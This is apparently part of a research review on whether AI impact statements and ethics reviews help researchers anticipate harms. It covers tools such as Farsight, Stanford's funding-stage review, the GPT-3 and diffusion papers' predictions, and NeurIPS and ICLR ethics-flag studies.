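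Twelve of the 15 agreed that the template had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider harms. All 15 would recommend it to other researchers, but eight would not say they would use it again, mostly because it was too long or did not suit their field. One intern would fill it in "if properly incentivized", for instance if the team were going to discuss the answers at a meeting.

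These results show that a template can get willing people to engage with harms for more than an hour. We can't tell from them whether the answers were good, because Deng and colleagues chose not to analyse what the interns had written about unpublished projects. The study also had no comparison group, so the interns might have got some of the same benefit from 81 minutes with a blank page. They had volunteered, whereas full-time researchers had been reluctant to give up the time.

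### Farsight

In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tried to help people anticipate harms earlier and with less effort. They built their tool for people who create applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a large language model like those behind chatbots. In a preliminary study of ten prompt writers at Google, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI normally considered harms while writing prompts, compared with three of the four who had such expertise.

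Farsight runs alongside the program in which the user writes a prompt. Each time the user runs the prompt, Farsight converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these numbers with those for more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and harms. A small symbol shows how many reports are similar to the prompt and becomes more conspicuous as that number rises.

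If the user clicks the symbol, a sidebar opens with headlines about the most similar incidents. Below them are possible uses of the application, each with a possible harm. A language model has generated these uses and sorted them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuses. The user can then open a tree diagram and expand it one level at a time, from the application to its uses, the people each use affects, and the harms they might suffer. For an application that comments on school essays, one use might be teachers giving feedback, the people affected might be students, and the harm might be feeling that nobody has read their work. The user can edit, delete or add to any of this, and rate how severe each harm would be.

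Because the warning symbol measures resemblance to past news rather than danger, it can flag a harmless prompt on a much-reported subject and may miss a dangerous application without a precedent. Hecht and colleagues' press-coverage threshold had the same weakness. The generated uses and harms partly make up for this, since they do not have to come from a reported incident.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google, most of them software engineers and product managers. Each participant first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a program for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it without the tree, or a document that combined two existing guides to harms. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. Two thirds of them also did a fourth task, which was about a maths tutor.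 For this task, those who had used the document switched to a version of Farsight, and the others switched to the document.

Participants produced about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This comparison somewhat favours Farsight, because the total included harms that the language model wrote and participants chose to keep. The lists participants wrote unaided are better evidence of learning. On average, participants listed 2.4 more harms after using the full version than at the start, and 3.0 more after using the simpler version, while users of the guide listed slightly fewer. All three groups had the same practice, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The tree doesn't seem to explain it either, since people learned at least as much without it.

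Participants also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started with technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more started by considering who would use the program and for what, and they more often considered people who would never use it.

Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the study, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool had produced them. Neither score changed significantly. But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Three raters scored the likelihood that a wrong summary would damage a journalist's reputation at 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. With scores this inconsistent, Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a real improvement or decline in quality.

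They tested what participants had learned immediately after the session, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. The version they tested also gave no advice on mitigation. Some participants thought of safeguards anyway, such as letting people appeal an automated decision, and one said they would reconsider whether to continue with the feature. Others felt anxious because they could do nothing about what they had learned.

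### Brainstorming in teams

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, studied how AI could help groups brainstorm the impacts of AI systems. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in total and provided an AI assistant in five of them. Six teams considered a companion chatbot, and four considered a medical system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Most teams followed a set method. Some traced chains of consequences from the product, while others imagined what a particular person would see, hear and feel.

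The AI assistant worked inside the team's shared whiteboard. It could give hints, group similar notes, find related incidents, and suggest benefits, risks and mitigations. An earlier version offered ideas unprompted every few minutes, but people in trial workshops called it intrusive and "patronising", so the final version waited until someone asked.

For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and outside raters judged those ideas more plausible and easier to engage with, though not more original. The increase was much smaller for risks, which rose by a fifth, from 80 to 96, than for benefits, which more than doubled, from 29 to 68.

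The assistant was less useful for the kidney system. Teams that used it listed 46 risks, compared with 42 for teams that didn't. Their risks were rated more specific to the system and their mitigations more effective, but most other ratings and participants' confidence did not improve. Govers and colleagues put the overall increase in ideas at 22%, although the counts they report (138 against 98) imply 41%. They concluded that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions, which would make it least helpful to the teams that most need outside expertise.

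The risks that teams identified themselves were also more systemic and longer-term than those the AI suggested, which mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. Teams tended to turn to the assistant when they were stuck or running out of time. One participant said that people under pressure became "less critical of what the tool said", and researchers with an hour left before a conference deadline are under more pressure than these teams were.

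In the chatbot workshops, people who had used AI listed more risks than those who had not, but afterwards they felt less anxious and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. The mitigations they found may have justified this, or filling a whiteboard may only have made the dangers seem under control. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had only three chatbot teams in each condition, so one unusually productive or cheerful team could have made much of the difference.

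### Plausible harms and actual ones

In both trials, raters judged whether a harm seemed likely, but nobody checked whether it later occurred. The trials are therefore evidence of better engagement, but they did not test foresight. A plausible list can be a poor prediction. Suppose one team lists ten harms and another lists fourteen. The longer list has a better chance of including the harm that later occurs, but if its four extra items are variations on privacy and bias, both teams may miss the same fraud. The second team also has more harms to investigate in the same amount of time.

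*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) came closer to a test over time. Its system matches new AI products with past incidents that might hold lessons for them, drawing on 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products. A language model rated its recommendations above those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons, and in 85.3% for products from the following twenty months. By that model's ratings, the matching still worked on newer products, but the study didn't test whether those products went on to cause similar harms.

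### Review before funding

Stanford University moved the analysis to the funding stage, when researchers could still change their plans and had a strong reason to do so. A major AI funding programme at the university released grants only after researchers had completed a review. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of that review.

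Applicants send a short statement with their proposal that describes the main risks to society and to particular groups, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how the research design applies those principles. For example, a team building AI to keep students from dropping out might realise that the system could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to retain. The team could then recruit an expert on inclusive education and test whether the system works equally well for different groups.

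The funding programme first judges the proposals on their merits. A panel drawn from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads the statements for the proposals the programme wants to fund. The panel can approve a proposal, return it with comments, ask to talk to the researchers or, in rare cases, reject it. It aims to find reasonable mitigations rather than eliminate every risk. When the panel is satisfied, it recommends that the programme release the money.

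The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large grants and on 29% of the smaller seed grants. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders in the research plan, dual use (harmful applications of a technology meant to do good), and whether the data represented the people concerned.

In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the Stanford review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews, they asked for even more structure and guidance. The survey is the most direct evidence so far of changed conduct. The review also addresses several of the problems researchers had described, because it comes early, gives them a reason to take part, and puts them in touch with people from other disciplines. Applicants in the British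 trial with nanoscientists were also asked to list risks before the research began, but most listed only minor ones, and at Stanford a panel could send such a list back.

Still, the 58% figure is self-reported, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new data set and collaborator to one more paragraph in the proposal. Researchers who depend on the programme for future grants may also have been inclined to speak well of it, although Bernstein and colleagues had people outside the review and the funding programme conduct the interviews.

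There was also no comparison group. Some researchers might have made the same changes after talking to a colleague or reading the referees' comments. The university could test this by randomly choosing which proposals to review first and which to review a few months later. People who didn't know which proposals had been reviewed could then compare the two groups' research plans before the second group began its review.

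## What happened afterwards: predictions compared with events, and flagged papers followed over time

No published study seems to have scored impact statements against later events, even though the first NeurIPS statements are now more than six years old. But researchers have compared other kinds of warning with recorded harms, and two famous statements from 2020 are easy to check informally. There is better evidence on whether researchers changed their conduct, because one team has followed papers flagged for ethics concerns after a conference rejected them.

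### Warnings and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. The developers' risks came from model cards, which describe models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, and the researchers' risks came from an MIT repository of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

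Malicious use, mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, accounted for 22% of the incidents, 17% of the risks researchers described and only 4% of those developers described. Compared with the incidents, researchers also wrote less about misinformation (6% of their risks against 13% of incidents) and far more about socioeconomic and environmental harms (18% against 4%).

These gaps are weak evidence about foresight, because someone who lists ten kinds of bias and one kind of fraud has still foreseen the fraud. Rao and colleagues did not check whether each warning came before the harm, and they counted duplicates, although 96% of the risk sections in model cards were exact copies of others. The incidents are also a skewed record of harm. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, reporting favours "acute, legally actionable,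 and media-legible events" over slow or private ones. A translator's gradual loss of work, for example, may never appear in a database, unlike a faked video of a politician, which makes the news the same day. Researchers may therefore be right to worry about socioeconomic harms.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies had disclosed AI risks before related incidents occurred. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks. The researchers sorted risks into 24 types and matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings that the companies involved had made before and after. In 45% of cases, the company had already disclosed that type of risk. In half, it disclosed the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system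 failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

Researchers could score impact statements in much the same way, but they would also have to count false alarms. Allmendinger and colleagues started from the incidents, so a company that disclosed all 24 types of risk would have got a perfect score. A company may also leave out a harm it foresees, because it doesn't expect investors to care. And incidents are easier to link to companies than to papers, since news reports usually name the product but not the research behind it.

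### Two famous statements

Two papers from NeurIPS 2020 are exceptions because their methods became widespread. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of random noise to a picture, so it can turn pure noise into a new picture. Later image generators such as Stable Diffusion use this method.

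The table compares later events with the harms the two teams named. The comparison is informal and relies on hindsight to pick the events.

| Harm | Paper | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | GPT-3 | Named, later documented |
| Student cheating | GPT-3 | Named, later documented |
| Political disinformation | Both | Named, later documented |
| Abuse of legal and governmental processes | GPT-3 | Named, little evidence at scale |
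| Biases growing stronger as generated images fill the internet | Diffusion | Named, little evidence at scale |
| Lost work for writers | GPT-3 | Documented, not named |
| Lost work for artists | Diffusion | Alleged, not named |
| Harm to vulnerable chatbot users | GPT-3 | Alleged, not named |
| Sexual images made without consent | Diffusion | Documented, not named |

Besides listing possible misuses of GPT-3, Brown and colleagues monitored forums where people discussed misinformation, malware and fraud, and consulted professional analysts about state-sponsored groups. They concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was "not immediate", but that much more reliable models could change this. They also measured bias and found, for example, that for 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one. This is serious engagement, although measuring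 a bias the model already has is different from predicting a harm.

Some of the predictions in the GPT-3 paper, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", held up well. The paper listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" as a potential misuse more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and students' use of chatbots for coursework is now a familiar problem in schools and universities. It is unclear how much of this cheating is new, since students could already buy essays.

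Less than two years after opening GPT-3 to outside developers, OpenAI compared its expectations with events in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). It reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse the model, so the earlier phrase "not immediate" looks a little optimistic. OpenAI's staff had concentrated on political influence campaigns but found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had failed to anticipate some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

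OpenAI also misjudged which form of disinformation to guard against. It had expected people to generate long misleading articles, so it limited the length of the model's output. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on violations of its rules, and the company came to believe that short posts might be the greater danger.

Brown and colleagues did not mention job losses when they discussed GPT-3's impacts. By 2022, OpenAI had learned of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, which sometimes contributed to job displacement and sometimes to new jobs. Brown and colleagues had written that the model's impacts were numerous and that they would focus on misuse and bias, so they may have thought of job losses and left them out.

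The GPT-3 team also did not discuss people who might become attached to a chatbot or act on its advice. Tech Policy Press reported in October 2026 that eight US state attorneys general had sued OpenAI that month, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, and that it assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says that it has built strong protections for different age groups. The alleged harms involve a conversational product that OpenAI launched in late 2022 and has changed many times since, so it would be harsh to blame the GPT-3 team for not describing them, although people have been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s.

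In a three-paragraph broader-impact statement, Ho and colleagues warned that people could use image generators to fake pictures and videos of "high profile figures for political purposes", and that better generators might make fakes harder to detect. Rao and colleagues describe a faked video in which a US congressman seemed to promise military support for a Taiwanese party before the 2024 election. This fits the prediction, although fake videos can be made without a diffusion model.

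The omission of sexual images is more surprising. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornography in 2017, so the harm was already well known by 2020. Anyone applying Hecht and colleagues' press-coverage threshold would have found it. In December 2026 the European Commission announced that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, had begun to apply. The ban is good evidence that lawmakers consider the harm serious, though it doesn't show how many people have suffered it.

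Ho and colleagues foresaw that artists might use their method, and counted this as a benefit. In January 2023 three artists sued the makers of several image generators for using artists' work as training data, alleging among other things that the generated pictures compete with the originals. The lawsuit does not establish how much income artists have lost, but it suggests that researchers can predict an application correctly and still overlook the people it will harm, because those people are not the ones using it.

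Whether the diffusion team failed to predict sexual images depends on how broadly one reads their statement. They referred to "numerous well-known malicious uses of generative models", which could cover almost anything. If this phrase counts as a prediction, almost no statement about image generation can fail. If only specific harms count, most statements will fail, including some by authors who knew about the harm and thought it too obvious to mention.

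We can't judge from two papers how well NeurIPS authors in general foresee harms. These two became famous because their methods spread, which also made harm more likely. The GPT-3 statement was far longer than most, and OpenAI had been studying misuse since 2018, so the NeurIPS requirement deserves little credit for what the team foresaw. In a fairer test, evaluators would choose papers at random and list the later harms before reading the statements. They would also compare the statements with what a well-informed outsider, such as a technology journalist, would have written in 2020, to see whether the authors' special knowledge added anything.

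### Ethics review at NeurIPS

Ethics review lets conferences change what researchers do, whether or not the researchers foresaw any harms. In 2020 NeurIPS sent only 13 papers to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. It rejected four of them, and *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer-science blog, pointed out that outsiders could not tell what criteria it had used.

NeurIPS expanded its ethics review process in 2021. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), any technical reviewer could flag a paper by ticking a box and choosing the type of concern. The conference then aimed to assign two ethics reviewers to each flagged paper, whatever its technical merits. The ethics reviewers joined the discussion, and authors could reply to them. The chairs decided the few serious cases. They described the process as "educational, not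 prohibitive", and the outcomes were consistent with that description.

| Year | Submissions | Papers with ethics flags | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 9,000 | 13 went to ethics review | 4 rejections, 7 conditional acceptances |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 1 rejection, 8 conditional acceptances |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | 4 data-set papers severe enough for rejection or conditions |
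| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | None given |

The 2021 row leaves out a separate track for data sets and benchmarks, where the conference rejected one more paper partly for ethical reasons. For 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gave figures that add up to 500 flagged papers, but the following year's chairs put the total at 474.

Conditional acceptance clearly has some influence on researchers. In 2021 the chairs made acceptance of eight papers depend on mitigations that the ethics reviewers had suggested, and all eight were eventually accepted. But they made up fewer than one in a thousand submissions.

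Reviewers were inconsistent in which papers they flagged. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent sets of committees. One set flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, so the flags were not purely random, but most depended on who happened to read the paper. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. When two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue in about 35% of cases. Technical reviewers also overlooked papers that used data sets withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the chairs had to find these papers by searching for keywords.

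False alarms continued in 2022, when Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers. Data-set papers had more problems, often involving consent or privacy. Of the 81 that were flagged, 31 had confirmed issues, and the ethics chairs considered 25 of those serious and four severe.

NeurIPS (2023) reported that the share of flagged papers had fallen from 4.37% to 3.77%, and its ethics chairs interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. They may be right, but 2023 was also the first year that reviewers had to name a specific concern, which may have discouraged casual flags. Because flags are so inconsistent, a small fall in the rate is weak evidence of a change in the research.

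### What ethics reviewers ask for

Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. In 51% of the reviews, the ethics reviewer asked authors to identify or discuss an issue, and in 27% for something closer to mitigation. Reviewers asked authors to add material in two thirds of the reviews and to remove material in only 6%. One reviewer, for example, recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether faces were attractive. Another objected to a data set of tiny images that its creators had withdrawn. The paper's authors said they had used it only because an earlier paper had, and agreed to replace it.

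Authors replied to 58% of these reviews, and whenever they replied they were open to at least some of the suggestions. These figures probably make authors in general look more cooperative than they are, because the sample consists almost entirely of accepted papers. The reviews of 215 rejected papers were not public. Across all the ethics reviews that year, Bengio and colleagues counted replies to only 31%. Authors who reply also have an incentive to sound agreeable, since their paper is still under review. Unless acceptance was conditional, nobody checked whether they kept their promises.

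### Flagged papers after rejection

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked at what authors do once that pressure has gone. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes every submission and its reviews, even if the paper is rejected. Among 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, they found 2,498 with ethics flags. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

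Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been withdrawn or rejected. Many rejected papers reappear elsewhere under a new title, so the team searched a publication database for similar titles, authors and abstracts. They read the 601 best matches and kept the 446 they were confident came from the same project. For each, they found the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

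In 217 cases (49%), authors had changed nothing relevant to the concern. In 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of harms or softening a claim. In the remaining 76 (17%), they had changed their methods, procedures or both. Some had removed information that identified people, obtained consent, restricted access to data or added safety tests.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to include different outcomes. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. When a paper was rejected, some of these concessions disappeared from its next version. The authors may never have meant them, or may have decided that the new reviewers wouldn't ask about the issue. In most of the 25 cases only one reviewer had mentioned the ethical concern, so new reviewers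 were fairly unlikely to bring it up.

Three of the 25 researchers invited for interviews agreed. The first had mostly added tables and metrics, and said that peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". The second thought several criticisms were fair but saw the main one as a matter of presentation. That researcher's team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods and results essentially unchanged, and compared review to a "coin flip". Two NeurIPS committees rarely flagged the same paper, which lends some support to that comparison. None of the three described an ethics flag as a reason to change the direction of their research, though three volunteers can't represent all flagged authors.

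Nishi and colleagues called the 17% figure concerning. It is low, but some of the other authors may have responded appropriately. If ICLR's flags are as unreliable as those at NeurIPS, many of the 217 unchanged papers may have had no real problem to fix. Some of the 153 authors who changed only their wording may have done what the reviewer wanted, since ethics reviewers at NeurIPS asked for more discussion about twice as often as for mitigation.

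The study also has no comparison group. Authors routinely revise rejected papers, and some of the 76 might have made the same changes without a flag, so the share of matched papers that changed their methods or procedures because of a flag is probably below 17%. But the study misses authors who abandoned a project after a flag, which could be the largest effect. The team found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers, and some of those authors may have given up for ethical reasons. Many others will have given up for ordinary reasons or published under a title that the search missed.

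These results concern flags rather than impact statements. A flag is a specific objection from someone who can affect the paper's score, so it might influence authors more than a general instruction to reflect. If flags rarely change the research, statements alone probably change it even less often. However, authors may resist criticism from a stranger that they would have accepted if they had thought of it themselves.

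Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags. This would make it harder to drop a concession quietly, but it would also pass on mistaken flags, so the team suggests that an independent ethics reviewer assess each concern afresh. They also recommend that conferences offer ethics review before the full paper, when authors can still change their plans. Stanford's review does this at the funding stage.

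Because reviewers flag papers inconsistently, researchers could build the missing comparison group. There must be many pairs of rejected papers that raise much the same concern, but in which reviewers flagged only one paper. Following both papers in each pair, including those that never reappear, would give a much better estimate of how often a flag changes the research.
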